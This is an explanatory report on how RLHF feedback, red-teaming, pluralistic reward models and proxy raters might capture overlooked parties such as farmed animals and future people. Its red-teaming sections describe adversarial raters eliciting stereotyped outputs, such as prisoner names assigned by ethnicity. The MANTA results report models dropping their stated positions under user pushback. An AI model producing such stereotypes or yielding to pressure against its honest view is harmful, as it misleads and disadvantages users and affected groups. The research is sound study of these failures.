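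Some raters recognised that they tend to overlook certain groups. One woman wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of the challenges disabled people face and tended to overlook their needs. Another had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection saw that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. A developer would want this kind of correction, because the requirement was already in the advertisement and she only needed to look again to see the problem.

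Other workers wrote almost nothing, and several found it uncomfortable to revisit painful memories or think about their own privilege. The task took 32 minutes on average, at £9 an hour, so each person's two ratings cost about £4.80. The study didn't involve training a model. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't establish how often reflection changes a rating. A second reading might have helped as much without the questions about identity.

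Reflecting on their own identity also seems to help raters consider some groups missing from the pool more than others. A rater who thinks about being a native speaker may go on to think about people who aren't. Thinking "I am a white woman" is less likely to lead a rater to consider chickens, or people who will drink from a polluted river in a century.

Naming the affected parties on the form, as *PrivacyAlign* does, is more direct. A form for menus could read, "This menu also affects farm workers and the animals. Does that change your choice?" The evidence that this would work is encouraging but indirect, and comes mainly from the role attention played in Schulze-Tilling's canteen experiments.

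Raters might, however, take the question as a hint about what the developer wants. One check would be to instead name the wholesaler's owners, who profit from the cheaper menu. If this moved as many choices towards menu A as naming the animals moved towards menu B, raters would be responding to the hint rather than to the animals.

A developer can name only the parties it has thought of. An open question, such as "Who else could this affect?", avoids that problem but relies on raters to think of the missing parties. CoVal's format would suit a combination of the two, in which the first raters list affected parties and later raters see the list before choosing.

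Group discussion can do the same thing in person. If 5% of people notice the chickens, a group of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one person who does. That person would have only one of 12 votes, but in a discussion they can tell the other 11, who may turn out to care. The other 54% of groups might never mention the chickens unless an organiser invites someone to speak on the chickens' behalf.

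Discussion is harder to organise than rating. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams the company funded to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Many of the teams found that opinions could change from one day to the next and that people were hard to reach across digital and cultural divides, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. Polarised groups also struggled to agree.

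A developer doesn't need to hold a discussion about every menu, though. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered general principles from a representative sample of American adults and used them to train a model. A principle such as "mention serious harm to animals when a cheap alternative avoids it" would cover many requests. If the other participants and the developer accepted that principle, one group that thought of the chickens could affect far more answers than one attentive rater could.

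## Can raters paid to find failures see what ordinary raters miss?

Besides diversifying the rater pool, a developer can pay people to look for failures that ordinary raters have missed. In this practice, called red-teaming, adversarial raters choose questions to try to make the model fail and report the failures they find, while ordinary raters only judge the answers they are shown.

Searching for failures helps most when they are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads a model to recommend something dangerous to farm workers. A rater who judges answers to 500 ordinary requests has about a 5% chance of seeing one of these failures. A former farm worker who can choose the questions might find one within an hour.

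### Paying for errors the model is sure of

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), tested this idea on a model that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the model correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages, someone inspecting random pages must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed. Inspecting pages the model classifies with low confidence finds errors faster, but misses those made with high confidence. Those might involve a kind of hate speech the model's builders never considered, such as hatred of people with dwarfism.

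The researchers hired workers online to submit pages that the model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's classification immediately, and trusted judges later checked whether it was wrong. In an early version, every error earned the same bonus, and workers mostly sent harmless pages that the model had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for hateful pages that the model had failed to flag. They also paid larger bonuses, up to 50 cents, when the model was more confident in its error.

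In the final version, 27% of the hate-speech submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages sampled across all levels of the model's confidence. For a second model, which detected adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence.

The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success rate. They saw the verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% excludes pages they tried and dropped. But sampling would rarely have found the confident errors.

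Attenberg and colleagues assumed that everyone would accept the right answer once they knew it. That is roughly true of hate speech, but people disagree about whether a wedding menu should take the welfare of chickens into account.

### Who has done the searching

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which all 324 adversarial raters lived in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were white, 10 Black, 3 Asian and 1 Hispanic. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

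The raters' instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", with a few suggested topics and no definition of harm. Anthropic's map of the attacks includes a cluster labelled "animal abuse", so some raters thought of animals. But most people already condemn animal abuse, and there is no sign from the label that anyone checked whether the model's recipes took account of how farmed animals live.

Adversarial raters rarely test ordinary advice. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) sorted nearly 15,000 conversations by topic, some from three red-teaming exercises and the rest from users who had reported a bad answer. Requests for advice and recommendations were the largest group of user reports, at 30%, but made up only 0.4–1.3% of the conversations in each exercise. A request for a wedding menu would belong in that group.

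Google DeepMind ran STAR, one of the three exercises, with 225 adversarial raters. Many had to try to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular gender and ethnicity. For half of these attacks, the rater belonged to the targeted group, but those raters were no better than outsiders at making the model fail.

Belonging to the group mattered more for judging the results. Members said the model had broken the rule on hate speech 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders. Members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. For the rule on stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper gives the combined figure for outsiders as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but neither matches the 41% reported for outsiders on each rule.

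The assignments named the group to attack. STAR therefore couldn't show whether members think of harms that outsiders would never look for.

Participants had more freedom in a 2024 exercise by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries first listed common biases in their own countries. They then asked four models everyday questions, in English and in a regional language, without trying to trick them. They flagged 2,209 answers, of which annotators confirmed 1,335 as biased.

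In one case, a participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with "relevant names". The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The participant recognised three racial stereotypes in what many outsiders would have read as a harmless story about remorse.

None of these exercises measured what share of failures only a particular group could find. The nearest figure is from Singapore, where 9.5% of the confirmed failures fell into a category for biases specific to one country, such as caste in India. But nobody asked outsiders to look for the same failures. The figure also leaves out any country-specific failures that the organisers counted under race or gender, where the prisoners' names would probably belong.

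Measuring the share of failures that only locals find would take a team of locals and a team of outsiders, with the same model, instructions and time. Suppose locals find 60 different failures, outsiders find 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Then 40 of the 90 failures, or 44%, came only from locals. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. Their formula gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150 failures in all, so 60 would remain undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the teams search independently, and the estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same failures.

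Choosing people by country can also miss groups within it. IMDA's summary of the South Korean experts' concerns covers gender, region and appearance, among others, but not universities. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. One, a private tutor, based a test on parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The participants made 82 red-teaming attempts and judged 52 successful. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that people outside this group would have found less.

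During the work, the participants' distress rose sharply, they felt worse about their group's standing, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. A developer who relies on people's experience of prejudice is asking them to go through some of it again.

### From a report to training data

In Anthropic's exercise, the attacks supplied training data directly. After each message, the adversarial rater saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model to score the other answer higher, then used it in RLHF. Larger models trained this way were harder to attack.

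IMDA collected its data mainly to build tests, so the prisoners' story would need more steps to reach a model's training data. A developer would have to accept it as harmful, write a version whose names don't follow the stereotypes, and add the two versions to the preference data as a pair. The finding could be lost at any of these steps.

The developer's definition of harm might exclude the story from the start because it contains no insult or threat. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, while 53 reused an existing list of risks. If an early list omits a harm, papers that reuse the list can keep omitting it for years.

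Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers to see how much the definition of harm matters. The share counted as harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of the 48 answers that a human had marked as harmful, and 23 of those 35 were responses to requests for misinformation.

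After a participant flags an answer, an annotator has to confirm the failure. In Singapore, annotators confirmed 67% of flagged answers in regional languages but only 49% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign, though not proof, that models' safeguards are weaker outside English. But these are percentages of flagged answers, so they depend on the annotators as well as the models. During the event, people who knew each regional language scored the answers in it, while IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English ones. The staff may have rejected some English reports because they didn't recognise a Vietnamese or Korean stereotype.

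Confirmed failures can have little effect once the developer combines them with ordinary ratings. Suppose the preference data contains 1,000 comparisons between stories with stereotyped and unstereotyped names. Raters who don't notice the stereotype choose that version 55% of the time because it sounds more natural. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the stereotyped version 0.20 higher. Adding 20 confirmed failures, each a pair in which the unstereotyped version is preferred, reduces this gap only to 0.16. To close it, the developer would need 100 such pairs, or would have to count each of the 20 five times.

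STAR's method gives a lone objector more influence. Two raters judged each conversation and explained their verdicts. If the verdicts were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, a third rater read both explanations before deciding, and all three verdicts stayed in the data. A rater who recognised the pattern in the prisoners' names could point it out to a third rater who had missed it. Weidinger and colleagues found the third raters' reasoning thoughtful, but they didn't compare the results with a majority vote.

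The developer may also choose not to act on a risk that adversarial raters identify, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) advises that organisations don't need to address every such risk.

### Searching where the instructions point

Adversarial raters can miss a harm because their instructions direct them elsewhere. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and automated methods, and concluded that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. It also simulated 22,500 attacks and found that changing only the instructions affected how often attacks succeeded. The attackers were AI models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

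In Singapore, participants earned points for finding biases against groups of people, so someone who noticed that a recipe ignored the chickens had no reason to report it. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but had them look for leaks of private data instead. Even a more diverse team would then have had little reason to report the prisoners' names.

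None of these exercises told human raters to look for harm to animals or future people. Sentient Futures thinks other kinds of feedback are especially unlikely to correct blind spots about animals. MANTA comes closest to an exercise about an absent party, but it is a test that uses scripted conversations instead of human adversarial raters. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running 1,088 of these conversations with each of seven models.

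The user begins each conversation with a practical question whose answer affects an animal but which doesn't mention its welfare, such as which citrus-spraying collar to buy for a barking dog. The user asks about welfare directly in the second message and pushes back in the next three, for instance by saying that higher standards would ruin farmers. An AI grader scored the model from 0 to 1 for raising welfare in its first answer, and from 0 to 1 for keeping to its stated position in the last three.

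| Model | Raises welfare unprompted | Keeps its position under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The models almost never raised sardine welfare unprompted (0.10) and seldom raised shrimp welfare (0.26). Once sardine welfare came up, they held their position about as well as they did for invertebrates in general (0.40). Their initial silence therefore seems at least partly due to inattention rather than a settled view that sardines don't matter.

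Models held their position best for pets (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). Much of this gap may come from the situations, since questions about dogs are often about care and those about shrimp are often about cooking. When only the species in a question changed, the average difference was just 0.03, although some of these swaps were between similar animals, such as crayfish and shrimp.

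The scores are rough. A Claude model wrote the questions, which may have raised Claude's score on the first measure. Three experts who rescored 40 of Claude's conversations hardly agreed about how well it kept its position, and their scores averaged 0.27 lower than the AI grader's.

A script can reveal only the failures its writers thought to test. Human adversarial raters with the same brief could look for others, but they would have to imagine the animal's position, because a shrimp can't be a rater. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which studies red-teaming through invented characters, warns that third-person personas may shift the results away from people's real experiences.

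Paying raters to find failures could also bring the blind spot back. In *Beat the Machine*, workers earned the bonus only when the judges agreed that the model was wrong. If the judges come from the ordinary rater pool and see nothing wrong with a menu written without regard for the chickens, adversarial raters will soon learn to stop reporting such menus.

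## Can separate reward models represent separate groups?

Separate reward models can stop a majority from outvoting a smaller group, but only if someone supplies judgments for that group. When a developer trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons, 20 that flag stereotyped names can have little effect among 1,000 ordinary ones. Keeping the groups' judgments separate lets the developer decide openly how much weight to give each group.

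### How one reward model loses a minority

As in the earlier worked example about harm to animals, a single reward model fits the average of all its raters' choices, so a small group has little effect on it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the gap between the reward learned from all raters and a group's own reward has a lower bound that rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

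To test this, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes and trained a single reward model on various mixtures of the two groups' ratings.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

A developer could easily miss this failure. If the test data had the same 10:1 mixture as the training data, overall accuracy would be about 69%, the same as with two equal groups.

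*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also argues, again from controlled data, that a single averaged objective serves minorities badly. There is less evidence from people. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues showed three annotators 150 pairs of answers and asked them to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A public reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when a prompt had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several.

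### Choosing a jury

One alternative is to predict each rater's score and then choose which raters' predicted scores to count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this for toxic comments, using a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each scored from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people. The model predicts a person's score from the comment, the person's demographic groups and what it has learned about that person.

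To judge a new comment, a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system randomly selects raters who match, predicts the score each would give and averages the scores. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of the averages.

The predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. A version given only raters' groups missed by 0.81, so information about the individual helped more than information about the group. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

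Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of 12. The 16 usable juries gave non-White people 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, and on average they changed 13.6% of the standard model's verdicts. Some of those changes may have come from the better prediction method rather than from who was on the juries. A jury with the dataset's own demographic mix would have shown how many, but the researchers didn't report one.

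Jury learning lets a developer choose how much a group of raters counts, however rare the group is in the dataset. In the earlier worked example, about 28% of raters had to notice a harm to animals before the votes split evenly. A developer could pass that threshold by giving four of the 12 jury seats to people who notice the harm, even if they were only 2% of the dataset. But the developer would have to know about the harm to choose those people. Jurors also have to come from the dataset, which excludes chickens and people not yet born.

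Gordon and colleagues tested a classifier, not a chatbot, but Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar step for RLHF. They would predict how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, combine the predictions by an explicit rule, and use the result as the reward.

### Inferring a rater's type

Jury learning needs to know who the raters are. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead infer a rater's type from a few of their choices. One network, the encoder, compresses those choices into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores an answer using both the text and z. Training maximises

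E[log P(choices | z)] − λ · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when z helps predict the rater's choices. The second penalises the encoder's estimate, q, for moving away from a fixed starting distribution, p, which discourages the encoder from fitting noise in a few answers. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The main language test of variational preference learning had two simulated users. One always preferred the more helpful answer, and the other the more honest answer. With Llama 2, the method predicted 76% of choices correctly, compared with 47% for a single reward model. With four types of user and the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61% and 53%.

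The large gap with two users is partly a result of the design. The researchers removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so a reward model that couldn't tell the users apart had little chance of beating 50%. Real raters agree about many answers, so there is less to gain from telling them apart. The Llama 2 result also comes from a single training run.

Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method can fail without any obvious sign. The reward model can learn to ignore z, which turns it back into a single reward model for everyone. On the helpfulness and honesty data, the codes for different types of user merged into one cluster. They attribute this to noisy ratings and to reward models that can predict most choices from the text alone.

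To check for this failure, they reverse every choice a rater made and run the encoder again. If z stays the same, it contains nothing about what the rater prefers. One Llama model failed this check even on an easy task about favourite pets, while a smaller one passed. Kim and Kim reduced the problem by training the encoder to give mirrored codes to a rater and an imaginary rater who made the opposite choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a cruder failure in two simulated robot tasks, where the original method's encoder began to output invalid numbers.

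Even when this method works, it adapts a model only to its user. If the model infers that a couple cares mostly about price, it may recommend the cheapest chicken more confidently than before. The method can't infer a type for the chickens, because they make no choices it could learn from.

### Letting reward models disagree

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need neither names nor groups, only several votes on each pair of answers. They train a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, then models with 70% of the weight should score A higher. A set that achieves this for every pair is pairwise calibrated. Its error is

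E[(share of models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²]

The number of models needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε to keep this error below ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so the researchers build one model at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones do not explain.

The tests used four datasets, one of which had model-based scores instead of human ratings. In many cases, using two to four reward models gave a lower error than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

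That comparison understates what the single model can do by treating it as always choosing A or always choosing B. An ordinary reward model can represent a 70% preference as a reward difference of 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The set of models is more useful later, during reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues showed that training one chatbot on one reward can turn a 70% preference into near certainty. Chatbots trained on different rewards can keep giving different answers.

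Vote shares alone don't show which groups produced them. Suppose half the raters prefer the menu that is better for chickens, and half prefer the dye supplier that keeps a river clean. These could be the same people or two separate halves of the pool, and the shares would be identical. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't try to recover the real groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a similar warning. If two equal groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that gives each group the other's rate still matches the overall 50%.

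Pairwise calibration also gives a developer little reason to represent a rare concern. In the earlier example, the 5% of raters who noticed the harm to animals lowered the harmful answer's share from 62% to 60%. Ignoring those raters adds only about 0.0005 to a set of models' squared error on such pairs, and nothing on pairs that don't involve animals.

The developer still has to turn several chatbots into one service. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users a range of answers, letting each user pick a chatbot, or drawing one at random in proportion to its weight. With random draws, a chatbot with 10% of the weight gives about 10% of the answers.

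### Serving the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF trains one chatbot for everyone but judges it by the group it serves worst. Each group u has a reward model, r_u, and training looks for the model π that maximises

min over u of E[r_u(answer)] − β · (drift from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the algorithm can form them. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

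Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on film reviews written by GPT-2. Simulated raters in the 80% majority wanted positive reviews, and the 20% minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the same review can satisfy both groups.

In a larger test, they measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original Tulu 2 model's. The table gives the minority's results on three datasets.

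| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| P2 | 56% | 54% | 46% |
| P3 | 56% | 53% | 45% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 model by about 12 points on average. But the researchers describe training its reward models on equal groups. Equalising the groups accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain, and a developer could do that with a single reward model. Each test also used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

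Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that groups of unequal size are a problem for MaxMin-RLHF too. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, the minority's results got worse. The minority had to make up about 20% of the pool to come close to parity. A group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings, so a small group gets an unreliable one.

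One solution is to learn the features of a good answer from everyone's data, then estimate how much weight each group gives to each feature. This method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. It should work well for a minority that cares unusually strongly about something everyone notices, such as length, but help less with a harm that only the minority notices, because the other raters' choices contain little information about it.

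### Adding a party that nobody rated for

Suppose a chatbot can suggest roast beef (X), fried chicken (Y) or lentil curry (Z) for a wedding. Most raters love the beef, but 20% don't eat it.

| Menu | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: roast beef | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.74** | 0.10 |
| Y: fried chicken | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | **0.55** |
| Z: lentil curry | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

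Beef scores higher on average, but chicken scores higher under the worst-off rule. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If one policy gives the majority a certain amount more than another does and gives an already worse-off minority the same amount less, it has the higher average whenever the minority is under half the population, but it ranks lower under the worst-off rule.

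If we add a reward model for farmed animals, it gives lentils 0.8, beef 0.5 and chicken 0.1. Beef scores higher than chicken because one cow feeds many guests. Each dish's lowest score across the models is then 0.1 for beef, 0.1 for chicken and 0.5 for lentils, so the worst-off rule picks lentils.

Before the animals had a reward model, the same rule picked the menu that was worst for them. The rule protects only parties that have a model, and nothing in the training process would alert the developer that one was missing. Under the weighted average, adding a model for the animals isn't enough, because lentils beat beef only if that model gets more than 40% of the total weight.

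Someone must therefore decide which parties get a reward model, and who will supply the judgments for those that can't rate. Clustering raters by their choices doesn't settle this. Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at two, and the strongest division in a real pool might be between people who prefer long answers and those who prefer short ones. Raters who notice animals could be split between the clusters and outvoted in each. Demographic labels are also a weak guide to which groups need their own model.

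Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility of building several AI systems for groups that disagree, much as diners who can't agree might split up between restaurants. That could work for the people who use the systems. But farmed animals are affected by every system that plans menus, so giving them a separate system wouldn't help them.

### Comparing scores and limiting vetoes

The worst-off rule assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same for everyone. Preference data can't establish this, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding an arbitrary constant, such as 0.5, to all the animals' scores would fit their data equally well. But the lowest scores would then be 0.1 for beef, 0.55 for chicken and 0.5 for lentils, so the rule would switch back to chicken.

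Poddar and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their reward models for different users had very different scales. They replaced each answer's reward with its average probability of beating other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the menu scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, the same replacement makes the worst-off rule pick lentils, whatever constants anyone adds to the scores.

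But the result now depends on which other answers are on the list. If the chatbot had generated two more roast-beef menus almost identical to the first, the rule would have chosen beef. Near-copies score about 50% against one another, which raises the minority's low score for beef. Lentils would also be compared with beef three times instead of once, which lowers the majority's score for lentils. Developers who generate candidates by running one model repeatedly often get near-copies.

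Raj's *PEBS* corrects a different problem, that some raters give higher scores than others or use more of the scale. It fits a separate offset and slope for each rater, then pulls these towards the population average so that a few odd ratings don't have too much influence. The method reduced prediction error by 8.6% on PRISM and improved predictions by 9.7% on a dataset of harm ratings. This helps predict a particular person's scores, but the underlying reward model stays the same, so the correction can't add a consideration that the model lacks. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the correction also never changes which answer ranks highest for them.

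A party that gives every option a low score can also determine the choice. Suppose the developer adds a fourth party that gives beef 0.05, chicken 0.02 and lentils 0.04. Its score is the lowest for every menu, so the worst-off rule follows its ranking and picks beef. Compared with lentils, the fourth party gains 0.01, while the minority loses 0.4 and the animals lose 0.3.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal answers vary the most. That group may just have weak preferences, in which case the rule gives the most protection to the people who care least about which answer they get.

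A developer can soften the rule, which *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats as the extreme case of a wider family of rules. The geometric mean penalises low scores less severely, and in the two-group example it gives chicken 0.59 and beef 0.58. A developer can also set a minimum score and choose the answer with the best average among those that meet it. If the minimum is 0.3 and the fourth party is left out, only lentils pass once the animals have a reward model. Including the fourth party would rule out all three menus, so the developer would have to decide whether to take its scores literally.

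### Groups that misreport

Groups that have a say in the outcome also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. In the two-group example, the majority could claim that chicken and lentils are each worth only 0.05 to it. The lowest scores would then be 0.1 for beef and 0.05 for the other two, so the worst-off rule would choose beef, the majority's favourite. Adding the animals' reward model wouldn't change the result.

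Raters can manipulate an average in the same way. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 when two others give it a 6. If the rater reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4. The median is 6 in both cases, so the rater would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used instead.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines RLHF as strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. A looser version allows a small gain from misreporting.

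Ordinary paid raters probably have little reason to lie, since they may never use the model and don't usually know how the developer will combine their answers. An industry body or a campaign group rating on behalf of a party would have much more reason to lie.

Picking a participant at random and following their preferences removes the incentive to misreport. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule with this property. Drawing one of Halpern and colleagues' chatbots at random comes close to it. In the menu example, a random draw would select beef 80% of the time and chicken 20% of the time. It would never select lentils unless the animals were included in the draw.

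### What social choice theory settles

Some of these difficulties have no technical solution. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when people rank three or more options, no rule except dictatorship can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- It ranks A above B if everyone does.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

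Conitzer and colleagues say the usual way out is to relax the last condition. Standard RLHF may already do this implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled training can work like the Borda count, which gives an option a point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Adding near-copies of an option, like the three beef menus, can then change which option wins.

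Comparable scores would also avoid the problem, because averaging them satisfies all four conditions without a dictator. But those scores would have to come from a source other than pairwise choices.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. The median avoids this only because it applies to a narrower problem, in which people choose points on a single scale and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own point. Choosing among three menus usually doesn't meet those conditions.

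These theorems take the list of voters as given. A developer can use them to learn that a group's size doesn't matter under the worst-off rule, or that near-copies can change the result of a Borda count, but not to decide whether farmed animals belong on the list or how much they should count against a couple's budget.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people. The answers would be ranked under each principle, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. A ranking based on a principle against causing suffering could then favor the lentils even if no rater had thought of the animals, provided that whoever applied the principle knew how the animals lived.

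## Who could rate on behalf of animals and future people?

Somebody has to supply the judgments that train a reward model for farmed animals, or apply a principle against causing suffering. A developer could hire proxy raters, such as welfare scientists, advocates, or ordinary people asked to take the side of animals or future people. It could also write these groups' interests into the rules that guide training, or train the model on documents that express concern for them.

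### Experts and advocates

Welfare scientists come closest to asking animals what they want. They measure, for example, how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest or a perch, which shows how much she wants it. This is a kind of preference data, but it covers the hen's housing rather than a model's responses. If a model suggests two menus, someone still has to work out which housing conditions each menu would pay for.

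Two scientists could agree on every measurement of how farm animals live and still disagree about how much each animal's experience matters. Suppose a roast-beef menu for 80 guests uses a tenth of a steer that lived for 78 weeks, and a fried-chicken menu uses 40 birds that lived for six weeks each. The beef accounts for about 8 weeks of animal life and the chicken for 240. If all those weeks are equally unpleasant, only someone who gives a steer's week more than about 31 times the weight of a chicken's would judge the beef worse.

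A proxy for future people might rank the menus differently again, because beef causes far more greenhouse gas emissions than chicken. The lentil curry suits both animals and future people. But if the couple insist on meat, the developer has to weigh the interests of chickens against those of future people, which neither proxy can do alone.

Advocates for animals are unlikely to overlook the chickens, and some know as much as the scientists. But advocates also have a reason to exaggerate. Experts can also judge the same text differently, as those who rescored the MANTA conversations did. It may be better to have experts supply facts for the rating form and have someone else weigh them.

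### Speaking for the next generation

The most relevant experiments on using ordinary people as proxies come from Future Design, a Japanese research programme. According to *The Promise of Future Design*, the programme's main method is the "imaginary future person", a living participant who stands in for people who can't yet express their preferences.

In 2014, researchers at Kochi University of Technology tested the idea on students in groups of three. Each group represented a generation and had ten minutes to choose between two sums to share, which were 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen for the first group. Taking the larger sum cut both amounts for the next group by 900 yen. If every group took the larger sum, the fifth would get nothing, whereas if every group took the smaller one, each would get 2,700 yen.

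In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount an experiment in which some groups had one member negotiate on behalf of later groups. This proxy earned a share of the current group's money like everyone else, so had no financial reason to argue well for later groups. Groups with a proxy chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one.

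The proxies seem to have changed other people's minds. In groups with a proxy, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in the ordinary groups. However, about 30% of the proxies finished the discussion favouring the selfish option. The evidence is also weaker because the 60 group decisions came from only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier ones in its chain had chosen.

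*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) describes a repeat experiment with 396 people in Dhaka. Some groups had a proxy called the "minister of future". In others, all three members first imagined being the next group and agreed on what they would ask their predecessors to do. They then made the choice as themselves, and if the two answers differed, they decided between them by secret vote.

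| Place | What the group did | Groups | Chose the sustainable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochi | Discussed and decided | 25 | 28% |
| Kochi | Same, with one proxy | 35 | 60% |
| Dhaka | Discussed and decided | 42 | 31% |
| Dhaka | Same, with one proxy | 42 | 29% |
| Dhaka | All members first took the next group's part | 48 | 81% |

A single proxy had no effect in Dhaka, and Shahrier and colleagues suggest that the participants' attitudes explain why. On a separate test of how people share points with a stranger, about 60% of the Kochi students were cooperative, compared with about 20% of people in Dhaka. Attitudes can't be the whole explanation, because in Kochi the proxy made the most difference in groups where not everyone was cooperative.

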